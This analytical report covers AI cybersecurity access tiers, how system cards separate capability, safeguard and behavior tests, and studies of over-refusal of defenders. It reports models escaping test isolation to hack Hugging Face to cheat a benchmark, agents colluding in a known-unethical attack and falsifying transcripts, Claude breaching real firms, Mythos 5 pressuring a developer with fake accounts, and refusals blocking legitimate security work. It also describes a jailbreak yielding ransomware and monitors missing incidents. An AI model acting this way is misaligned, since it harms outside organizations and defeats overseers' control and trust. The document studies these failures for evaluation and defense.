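OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures how much the tier matters by testing several models on a set of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or getting around a login. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% on a Blue account. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red customers can use, completed 95.0%.

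A screenshot of a working chain of exploits from a Red account would show the product doing what OpenAI offers it for. The same output from Sol on an ordinary account would be rare, and quite possibly a sign that someone had bypassed a safeguard. Readers can't tell which case they are looking at if a report leaves out the account's access tier.

The Blue figure shows that the phrase "safeguards off" can mislead. Blue removes the outer guardrails that screen requests to Sol, yet Sol still refused nearly everything because OpenAI had also trained the model itself to refuse. The results are also limited because OpenAI wrote the test and did not say how many requests it contained, and the score measures how often a model complied, not how often its answers worked. GPT-5.6-Cyber also had extra training, so the gap between 2.0% and 95.0% reflects a different model as well as a different level of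 access.

The tier alone doesn't show which safeguards applied to a request. Daybreak is off by default, so an approved user gets the ordinary refusals until someone turns it on. Support also varies by model. In November, Blue loosened the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but left the standard ones on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol. A tester who wants others to understand a finding therefore has to report the model, the tier, the date, and whether special access was on for that request.

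### What a developer can verify

Both programs verify identity fairly well. Anthropic may ask applicants for a live selfie in addition to an identity document. Companies supply their registration number, and those that want Red Team Access must also show evidence such as a testing accreditation or a public credit for finding a flaw.

The owner's consent is much harder to check. Anthropic takes an in-house red team's word that its tests are authorized, and its published requirements do not include signed permission from the owner of every target. OpenAI relies mostly on the contract terms in its application form. Applicants guarantee that their answers are true, and a customer who misuses the access must cover OpenAI's costs if a victim sues. These terms may deter a respectable firm, but they do little to stop someone who plans to commit a crime. OpenAI acknowledges in the form that the checks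 will probably not prevent all misuse.

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, a red teamer compares Anthropic's program to the checks that banks run on their customers. Banks establish a customer's identity, learn what normal activity looks like for that customer, and watch risky customers more closely. The comparison is useful, but a request for an exploit may not specify a target, whereas a bank transfer specifies its recipient.

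In April 2026, Anthropic verified that the same red teamer was a security professional and granted approval within days, on the condition that ransomware stayed off limits. The red teamer then got Claude Opus 4.7 to write ransomware anyway. The program has changed a great deal since then, so this is weak evidence about the current tiers.

Developers try to judge the purpose of each request by monitoring. Anthropic requires members to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, and people review what its automated systems flag. Monitoring can miss a lot when an attack resembles research. Rankiteo's *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarizes a report on an unskilled attacker who used Claude and OpenAI's Codex to breach 14 companies. Across the sessions, Claude raised nine policy violations and Codex raised one. The summary does not say that the attacker had verified access, but a verified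 account would presumably have been blocked less often.

OpenAI also said it had trained GPT-6 Cyber to be more cautious about what users intend, Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*. The training followed a summer of incidents in which models broke out of their test environments, so a model may not stay on the agreed target even when the user is approved and the owner consents.

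### Stolen and borrowed access

The clearest known case of unauthorized people gaining access to a restricted model predates the current tiers. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give a few organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to it the same day.

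One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group used that person's credentials to get in. Fortune (2026) adds that they guessed where the model was from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

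The group reportedly used Mythos regularly, but not for security work, and apparently attacked nobody. Someone who measures added danger would therefore find little wrong. But if permission decides, every answer the group received was a failure, and no test of prompts or classifiers would have revealed it.

There is also a market for stolen AI accounts. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who received a $25,000 bill for usage he had not authorized, and an organization whose bill reached nearly $1 million. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined login tokens that malware had copied from infected computers. A token keeps a user signed in, so a thief who copies one may be able to enter the account without a password. Most of the 2,937 encrypted login tokens in the data came from OpenAI, and 1,843 tokens of all kinds had not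 expired when the data set came out in August. Okta sells protection against this kind of theft. Neither article is about verified security accounts, and no theft of a Daybreak or Cyber Verification account seems to have become public.

Both companies have tightened their rules anyway. OpenAI now requires individual members to use a physical security key, and it accepts GPT-6 Cyber requests from outside programs only from approved internet addresses. The key protects sign-in, but it may not help once malware has copied a token from a computer that is already signed in. The address restriction would help in that case, at least against a thief working from somewhere else.

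Access can also spread inside a customer's organization without theft. When a company on Anthropic's Team plan gets Defense Access, every user on the plan gets it, including people who do no security work. On larger plans, an administrator can choose who gets it.

### Objections from independent researchers and small firms

In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an angry November blog post, a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in the engineer's own product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer looked at the verification program and objected to handing over an identity document, waiting several business days and letting Anthropic keep the data, with no guarantee of approval. An open-weights model, which anyone can download and run, confirmed the flaw and helped fix it.

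Anthropic is addressing some of this. It now aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, and WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* mentions applicants who heard back from one of the programs within a business day. Organizations already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption for internal work, although a lone engineer is unlikely to have one. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organizations store the monitored data on infrastructure they control.

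But if the engineer's account is accurate, the safeguards blocked work that Anthropic meant to allow everyone to do, and the application process was compensating for an imprecise classifier. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

Independent researchers who do offensive work have a stronger complaint. Neither company lets individuals apply for the tier that covers exploit development, though OpenAI has made a few exceptions. Individuals can get Blue, the tier on which Sol completed 2.0% of OpenAI's advanced requests. Small testing firms can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access with a single recognized credential. Without one, a firm must be at least a year old and have at least two certified testers, which shuts out a new one-person consultancy. Reviews for that tier have been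 taking longer than the two-week target.

Rejected applicants may never learn why, because Anthropic's guidance commits it to emailing a decision but not a reason. Anthropic does list general grounds for refusal, including doubts about an applicant's identity, the risk that a government could compel access, and a customer base that is mainly military, intelligence or police. Applicants can try again after seven days, but they may have to guess what to change.

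These decisions also affect who wins business. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a competitive advantage in security, alongside talent and data. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, had said in April that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), which quoted him, also reported that OpenAI would at first limit its more permissive model to vetted vendors, organizations and researchers. Matin may be sincere, but any company that vets its customers has to turn some away.

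Anthropic offers another way around the problem by giving people the model's results without access to the model. It argues that misuse is most likely when a user can prompt a model directly, and much less likely when the user can receive only a patch or an alert. Its Claude Security runs Mythos over a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic launched the Mythos scans only for customers on its Enterprise plan, but they could serve many small firms well if those firms can buy them through a security vendor. The scans would not have met all the needs of the blogger, an engineer who also wanted to know whether attackers could adapt a published exploit for use against the product. Answering that question requires someone to try adapting the exploit.

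## How evaluation reports separate capability from failure

With each new model, developers usually publish a system card, a report on how they tested the model and what they found. A card for a model with strong security skills reports three kinds of test, and a successful break-in means something different in each. In a capability test, testers ask the model to attack a practice target, often with its safeguards off, so a break-in shows only that the model has the skill. In a safeguard test, they try to get forbidden help from the product with its safeguards on, and every success counts against the safeguards. A behavior test checks whether the model does things nobody asked it to do, such as attacking a computer outside the exercise.

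### Capability, safeguards and behavior

The Frontier Model Forum's report on managing AI cyber risk covers capability tests and safeguard tests in separate chapters. According to the Forum, developers often test a model before adding any safety measures, after adding them, and again shortly before release, because late training can make the model more capable.

Many capability tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Others use cyber ranges, which simulate a whole network. Both can make a model look more dangerous than it is, because testers usually supply hacking tools and a clear goal, the ranges may have no defenders, and the model may have seen a published solution in training. Companies also equip their models differently, which makes scores hard to compare.

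The Forum therefore recommends judging a model on several kinds of evidence. One is whether it can do the hardest parts of an attack, such as finding an unknown flaw, significantly better than other available resources. Another is a controlled trial that measures uplift directly by giving some people the model and others only the usual tools.

For safeguards, the Forum wants red teams to test systems "as they will be deployed", since safeguards that work well separately may leave gaps when combined. A safeguard that passed testing can also fail later when someone invents a new technique, whereas a model that has completed an attack keeps that ability.

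Even the Forum doesn't fully separate the categories, because it lists safeguard evaluations as a type of benchmark in its chapter on capabilities. Its report also has little on behavior tests, since it is mainly about people misusing models. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay from a Washington think tank, separates dangerous models from misaligned ones, meaning models that do not behave as their developers and users intended. A model that obediently helps a criminal is dangerous but not misaligned, while one that breaks rules trying to be helpful is misaligned but may not be dangerous.

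### How recent reports label their results

In its June card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored far higher than the older Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing exploits, but only modestly higher than Mythos Preview. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers detected the security work and passed it to that model. The two names make the results easy to read, because the Mythos score measures the underlying model's skill and the Fable score measures what a member of the public would get without a jailbreak.

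The September card for the 5.1 models is less careful. In its summary, Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 both have the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released. Fable's safeguards still block exploit writing, but a hurried reader could conclude that Anthropic had given those capabilities to everyone.

Safeguards can also lower scores on work that has nothing to do with security. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites a table where Fable 5.1 scores 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. The two share the same underlying model, and Anthropic attributes the gap to the cyber safeguards. When Fable returned in July, a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, which many users mistook for a decline in Fable itself. The blog post adds that in Anthropic's attack tests on the 5.1 models, every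 successful attack worked on the fallback model. A report that "Fable" gave a dangerous answer may therefore describe an answer from Opus.

The July card for Opus 5 shows why a single "cyber" score isn't enough. In five capability evaluations, Anthropic found that Opus 5 had improved at finding flaws but was still far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Opus 5's safeguards also treat the two skills differently, allowing users to look for flaws in source code but otherwise blocking what Fable 5's safeguards block.

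OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate chapters on jailbreak resistance, alignment and dangerous capabilities. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led capability tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and the core of an operating system, and built working exploits. OpenAI's newer *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also lists cyber capabilities and safeguards separately.

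Findings from government institutes often reach the public through these cards. The Opus 5 card includes capability tests that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on cyber ranges, while the Astra card includes AISI's tests of alignment and of how well people can monitor the model. "Tested by AISI" can therefore refer to several kinds of tests. CAISI's verdict on Fable 5's safeguards is apparently public only through Anthropic.

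SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which covers biological safeguards, has unusually clear labels. It tests several variants of the same underlying model, including one with no biological safeguards. The table shows how three kinds of variant responded to requests for help evading screening, apparently the checks that DNA manufacturers make on orders.

| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Response to the screening-evasion requests |
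|---|---|
| Early variant, separate classifiers off | Rarely refused |
| Updated variant, separate classifiers off | Refused every request |
| Variants with full production safeguards | Refused throughout the assessment |

A headline saying that GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refuses to help people evade biological screening could be true, even though no variant with the public product's safeguards gave that help. The early variant's behavior was still a weakness, because the model itself was supposed to refuse if a classifier missed something. OpenAI supplied the updated variant after SecureBio reported the problem.

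The next table compares what the four reports disclose about their main results.

| Report | Version tested | Safeguards in force | Test or standard | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, named separately | Classifiers on Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback | Exploit development and other skills | Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic, July | Opus 5 | Described apart from the capability tests | Five evaluations, plus AISI's cyber ranges | Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 |
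| OpenAI, September | GPT-6 Astra | Described apart from the capability tests | OpenAI's "Critical" capability level | The level's written conditions |
| SecureBio, December | Several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra | Stated for each variant | Biology benchmarks and refusal of specific requests | Earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra |

Anthropic compares its models mostly with its own earlier ones, which shows progress but not uplift.

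Testing time is harder to compare. Anthropic's thousands of hours of red teaming for Fable were the total across all testers. SecureBio gives dates instead. It got access on October 26, delivered preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on November 6 and finished on November 13. It had only a week with the updated versions, and the dates don't show how many people worked on them.

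### A capability level retold as a risk

On September 1, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra poses a "critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI based this classification on the model's capability. Under OpenAI's criteria, a model reaches the Critical level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

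OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra can do this "with the right tools and access", and that OpenAI strengthened the model's protections in response. The risk to the public depends on those protections as well as on the skill. Someone who reads "critical risk" may think Astra failed a safety test, but OpenAI had measured a skill and used the result to decide how much protection to add. Axios did describe the added safety work in the same article, and OpenAI's own use of the word "Critical" makes the mistake easy.

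Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, ties the 99% figure for Fable's new classifier to the technique that prompted the export controls. Reading a safeguard result like this as a measure of the whole model's safety would be the opposite mistake from counting an intended capability as a safety failure.

### Capability tests that reached real systems

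In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that models in their capability tests had broken into real organizations' systems. OpenAI's case became public first. In mid-July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but the company did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models were its own.

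OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that protect its public products to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the models off the internet, but they used a previously unknown flaw to reach it, then broke into Hugging Face for information that would help them cheat on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but an internal research model was responsible for much of the activity.

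Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two staff members of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated an attack by AI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI meant to isolate them. Many of the agents on the message board had tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. About 700 agents joined the attack, and their recorded reasoning showed that they recognized it as out of scope and unethical but took part to help the group cheat.

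OpenAI also missed warnings. A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on June 27, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs could have led to a faster response.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of a total of three real organizations. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise in a test environment from the AI security firm Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. But a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open.

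The next day, Muncaster (2026) covered the news under the headline *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies*. The headline fits OpenAI's models better, because they broke through a barrier, while Claude used a connection that people had left open.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. In September, Anthropic reported that this larger search had found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The result is reassuring but not conclusive. A separate check showed that some of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to classify its surroundings as simulated.

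Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that figure covers all runs. How often Claude attacks outsiders when it has the chance depends on how many runs had an open connection and a reason to use it. When Anthropic recreated a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

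Anthropic also changed its mind about what had gone wrong. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude's written reasoning kept describing the real internet as part of the simulation. This first reading was plausible, since a human tester who believed the network was sealed might also mistake a real server for part of the exercise.

Anthropic then reran the models from various points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 hardly changed its actions when given clearer evidence that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorized the attack. An internal research model had stopped on its own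 once it recognized a real target, but it continued in most reruns.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and partly to recklessness in pursuing the task. The company was judging its own models, but its second conclusion is more credible because it is less flattering than the first. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

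All these tests asked the models to hack, so the hacking itself was not a failure. The failures were that the companies and their partner did not seal the tests, and that the models carried on despite evidence that their targets were real or off limits. OpenAI's models found and exploited unknown flaws, while the three Claude incidents disclosed in July involved only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The Claude incidents are therefore much stronger evidence of how Claude behaves than of how well it can hack.

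They are also poor evidence about the safeguards on public products, because those safeguards were off. Anthropic checked the safeguards separately and found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

AISI reported another case on August 4, and this time the testers had opened the internet connection on purpose. Mythos 5, again without its cyber safeguards, took a series of unauthorized actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

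XenoSpectrum adds that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behave better. The improvement may come from training or from the models recognizing that they are being tested. If they behave well only because they recognize a test, they may be no safer in real use. Anthropic's evidence can't settle the question, because in its recreated exercise the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes.

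Both companies have since changed how they test. Anthropic has added a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution, so the model has to give up or break the rules. OpenAI's Astra card includes a test of whether the model leaves a honeypot (a decoy) alone while it works on difficult ExploitGym problems. Exploiting the assigned target counts as a success and exploiting the decoy counts as a failure, so a total count of exploits would mix the two. OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of Astra to training and evaluation, and plans to recommend security controls to outside testers.

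### What a report has to state

CSIS wants a capability evaluation to specify the harmful outcome, who might cause it and what that person or group already has. Evaluators should then identify the obstacle the model removes, how much faster or more reliable an attack becomes, and how much of the attack still depends on human help or physical resources. They should also consider whether the skill helps defenders, and disclose the limits of the test.

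The Forum's advice implies that readers of a safeguard test need to know whether the testers used the product as customers get it, what the developer's policy required for each request, and whether the testers repeated prompts, added jailbreaks or spread a request over several turns.

A behavior test needs a record of what the testers told the model and which systems it was allowed to access. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone online if the instructions had clearly listed which systems were in and out of scope.

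These details would make three findings about a hypothetical model hard to confuse. Without them, a newspaper could summarize all three as "AI model helps hack computers". In the first, the model ran without its classifiers and exploited an unfamiliar flaw in nine of ten attempts, while a weaker public model failed every time. In the second, the public product ran with the classifiers on and blocked 96 of 100 requests for exploits that its rules forbid. In the third, testers told the model to attack one server and left a second within reach, and it attacked the second in three of 50 runs.

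Readers also need to know how much the testers could see. Wijk and colleagues disclose that they spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment for the assessment and let the company redact non-public information. They did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report. They also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the evaluated transcripts, though only on a small scale. Since evaluators rely heavily on transcripts, they may increasingly have to explain how they know a transcript is accurate.

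Developers have some reason to withhold details. CSIS recommends that they publish enough about their methods for others to audit the results, but no instructions that would help someone misuse a model. Knowing the model version, the safeguards in force and the number of attempts helps an attacker very little, so the risk of misuse is a weak reason to omit them.

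## Whether harmful requests can be told from useful ones, and what mistakes cost

A developer has to decide what its model will refuse before anyone knows what a user will do with the answer. All four views of failure would be easier to apply if the text of a request always showed whether it was harmful, but developers often have to guess. If they guess wrong, the model may refuse to help a defender in the middle of an attack, or it may help the attacker.

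### Finding, fixing and testing as one loop

Katie Moussouris argues in a post for Luta Security that a model cannot lose the skill attackers want and still be good at repairing software. A programmer with a flawed file needs the model to fix the flaw, explain why the fix matters and write a test that confirms it works. Moussouris calls this "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security". She adds that the same is true of every capable model, including foreign ones not subject to American export controls.

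Her argument about finding flaws is well supported. If a developer blocks requests to find flaws, it must also block requests to repair them, or users can get the same information by asking for a repair, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5.

Her argument is weaker for exploits. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, an analysis by the AI-progress research group Epoch AI, treats finding a weakness and building an exploit as separate abilities. An attacker needs both, and they don't always improve together, as Opus 5's uneven test results showed.

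To check a repair, a defender often needs only an input that used to crash the program. An attacker has to turn that crash into control of the machine, which can take much more skill. A developer could therefore let a model reproduce a flaw but not use it to take control, and most of the loop that Moussouris describes would still work. This limit would also block some legitimate work, including much of penetration testing.

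Developers also say they should block some tasks, such as writing ransomware, for almost everyone because those tasks so clearly favor attackers. Moussouris's argument does not count against those blocks, since nobody has to write ransomware to repair a program. Tasks like exploit writing are harder to judge, because a developer has to weigh what attackers and defenders would each gain.

### Weighing a request by its content

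Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose a way to do that weighing. Most of them work at Irregular, the AI security firm, and Britain's AI Security Institute partly funded the work. They reject the common shortcuts of banning whole topics and trusting what users say about their purpose.

Their case against topic bans includes two nearly identical requests for help making software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco network device. Standard catalogs of attack techniques classify both the same way, because intruders use automatic startup to stay inside a system, and a ban on the topic would also treat them alike. But ordinary Windows programs start automatically all the time, and antivirus software often catches abuse. The Cisco request takes more expertise, is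 less likely to be legitimate, and concerns equipment that is worse at detecting intruders.

Stated intent is unreliable because attackers can lie or say nothing. Linder and colleagues asked three leading models, which they do not name, to search a company's cloud storage for files that seemed to contain passwords, copy them, and delete the past day's activity logs. The models complied, but they refused when the same request began with an openly malicious statement. In another example, three leading models refused to help collect users' posts from a website that tries to keep bots out, though this seems much less harmful than copying passwords and deleting logs.

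The framework rates the technical content of a request on five dimensions. The last column shows how the experts rated the cloud-storage request.

| Dimension | What it measures | Cloud-storage request |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful: the model does the core work |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow, assuming the user is an attacker | Medium |
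| Technical complexity | How much expertise the model's answer would show | Low to moderate |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve someone's security | Limited |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users would ask for this | Low |

The first two ratings are reasons to refuse, and the last two are reasons to answer. Technical complexity can count either way, because an expert answer gives more help to both unskilled attackers and inexperienced defenders.

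A series of requests about one private codebase illustrates the first dimension. Finding syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, finding common security flaws contributes a little, and writing exploits for those flaws contributes a meaningful part. If the user also wants the model to find vulnerable targets on the internet and attack them, the model is doing nearly everything. The librarian who wants flaws found in a booking form is asking for the second kind of help. The content of a request can therefore show how far toward an attack it goes, even when it can't show who is asking.

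The ratings don't determine which requests a model should refuse. The paper gives three sample policies, and the strictest allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. Under that policy, a model would refuse a request to review a company's internet address settings and suggest better protection for them. The most permissive policy would let a model change a company's monitoring so that traffic to certain addresses raised no alarm. Linder and colleagues write that the strictest policy would certainly block too much, but they do not recommend either of the others.

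The paper tests very little of its framework. It reports how models answered a few example requests, but the rest is expert judgment. Security experts wrote sample requests, rated them by hand and revised the dimensions until they could find no obvious counterexample. Nobody ran one of the policies on real traffic to see how many attackers it stopped or defenders it blocked. The experts sometimes disagreed about ratings, and the paper calls the ratings of legitimate frequency highly subjective. The framework may help people write more consistent rules, but a developer would still have to train a classifier to apply them, and the paper leaves that problem open.

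Ignoring stated intent also means that a hired tester and a burglar get the same answer to the same request. Linder and colleagues suggest giving verified users more permissive rules, which would bring back the question of whether a user has permission.

Any such policy rests on a calculation. Let *p* be the share of people making a certain request who are attackers, *H* the extra damage from answering one attacker, and *C* the cost of refusing one honest user. The developer should refuse when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. Suppose one requester in 100 is an attacker, an answer would add $50,000 of damage, and a refusal costs each honest user $200 of work. Answering all 100 costs $50,000 and refusing them all costs $19,800, so the developer should refuse. But if a weaker public model would give the attacker most of the same help, the extra damage might be only $5,000, and the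 developer should then answer. No one has reliable values for all three quantities, though researchers have measured how often models refuse honest users.

### How often models refuse defenders

Meta's *CyberSecEval 2*, a set of security tests from 2024, used artificial prompts to measure a "false refusal rate", the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Researchers have since built several other tests, but none has become the standard for security work. OR-Bench measures only over-refusal, while FORTRESS measures both over-refusal and successful jailbreaks.

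Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on December 1 that covers both mistakes, answering harmful requests and refusing useful ones, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. The company, which tests AI models, combines four public evaluations with its own test of whether refusals hold up under common jailbreaking techniques. But a security team can't tell from an overall safety score how often a model will refuse the team's particular work.

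The most detailed evidence on this comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI study of 2,390 requests from a national competition in which American college students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, so every refusal was a mistake.

| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
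| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analyzing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to incidents | 18.9% |
| Analyzing logs | 0% |

The study's broad definition of refusal includes advice to consult a professional and generic guidance that leaves out the useful details, so some of the students got part of an answer. Software sorted the replies by looking for typical phrases.

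Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words like "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. They were also more likely to refuse people who said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the user's defensive role, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers reworded the requests that mentioned either one to remove those statements, the rate fell to 13.7%. This drop is better evidence than the raw comparison because the tasks stayed the same.

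Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to associate claims of permission with jailbreaks, since attackers often make such claims. If so, models may refuse honest users because attackers have lied about having permission. Together with the cloud-storage example, this suggests that stating a purpose, good or bad, can make a refusal more likely, and that an attacker can avoid this by stating no purpose.

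The headline finding about attack vocabulary applies to only a small share of the refusals. The published rates imply that only about 5% of the requests, or roughly 120, contained the words, and these account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. The researchers also trained programs to predict which requests the models had refused. A program that used a numerical summary of each request's meaning ranked a refused request above an answered one about 83% of the time. A program that used only the attack words and the claims of permission did so 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models seem to have refused requests that resembled attacks in their general meaning, which is harder to fix than a list of forbidden words.

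The three models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current products, many of which use separate classifiers and offer special access to verified defenders. Newer figures from developers are hard to compare with these rates. Anthropic reported a 60% drop in blocked security requests for Fable 5.2 but gave no starting rate, so readers can't tell how many honest requests the model still blocks. In OpenAI's Daybreak test, most of the refusals were for work that OpenAI intends to restrict.

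### What a refusal costs

In *The safety penalty*, an essay for Cisco's threat research group Talos, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase to mean the time security teams lose when safeguards block legitimate work. An analyst whose model refuses to explain a piece of malware has to analyze it by hand, and the lost hours matter during an attack.

Bianco's main example is Hugging Face's response to the July break-in by OpenAI's models. The company's usual cloud model refused a forensic request during the investigation. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weights model from China, and the switch delayed the response. The attacking models had no classifiers to stop them, so the defenders had less freedom to use AI than the attacker did.

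The example shows that a refusal can interfere with a real emergency, but it is one anecdote, and Bianco doesn't say how long the delay was or whether it increased the damage. The essay has no measurements of its own and links to the Scale AI study for its claim about refusals. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in what security teams buy. Scale AI also has an interest, because it sells training data and its researchers recommend more training in which models learn from mistaken refusals.

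An open-weights model finished the job in both the Hugging Face case and the November blog post by an engineer whose security fix Claude Code had blocked. The harm was therefore a delay and some extra work. Hugging Face could switch quickly because its business is hosting such models, but Bianco warns that most organizations couldn't. He also writes that open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If that is right, a refusal hinders a well-prepared defender less than it used to, but it also does less to stop an attacker, who can use the same open model.

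Campbell and colleagues worry more about automated defense. A person can rephrase a refused question, but an AI agent responding to an intrusion might skip the refused step and report that it has finished. That seems plausible, though their study tested only single questions from people. Bianco advises security teams to record how often their models refuse. If several large teams published those records, along with the hours they lost to each refusal, they would supply the measurements that the debate lacks.

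### Harm from requests that models allowed

The opposite mistake appears mostly in reports about attacks. In fall 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign it calls GTG-1002. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes it as the first large-scale cyber espionage conducted almost entirely by AI.

Linder and colleagues use GTG-1002 to show that their own framework has limits, because requests that look minor when rated one at a time can add up to an attack. They conclude that developers also need systems that connect requests over time.

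A later case supports the same conclusion. The unskilled attacker who breached 14 companies with Claude and Codex triggered few recorded policy violations, so presumably many of the requests looked acceptable.

Other well-known incidents are poor evidence about mistaken answers. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that urges the United States to build up AI for both attack and defense, lists the Hugging Face break-in as a sign of growing danger. But the classifiers were off, so the break-in did not result from a classifier mistake. The consultancy also mentions reports that suspected Chinese state hackers used autonomous AI against several government organizations in an Asian country in August. If the hackers ran an open model on their own computers, no company could have refused their requests.

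Threat reports also cover only attacks that someone noticed and chose to publish, and they seldom show how much slower the attackers would have been without the model. Over-refusal studies count refusals well but don't measure the resulting damage. Researchers therefore can't yet say whether helping attackers or refusing useful requests does more harm overall.

The evidence supports treating requests differently according to the worst harm they could cause. Linder and colleagues point out that a small share of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm, while helping defenders brings benefits that add up across many ordinary requests. A developer that strictly blocks the few most dangerous tasks and is lenient about routine ones would avoid many refusals and still protect against the worst attacks. It would still need monitoring to catch attackers who split their work into routine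 tasks.

### Removing the skill from the model

Refusals and monitoring protect a model only while its developer controls it. Once people can download a model's weights, they can run it privately and train its refusals away. Some models barely refuse to begin with. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weights model from China's Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not block exploit development.

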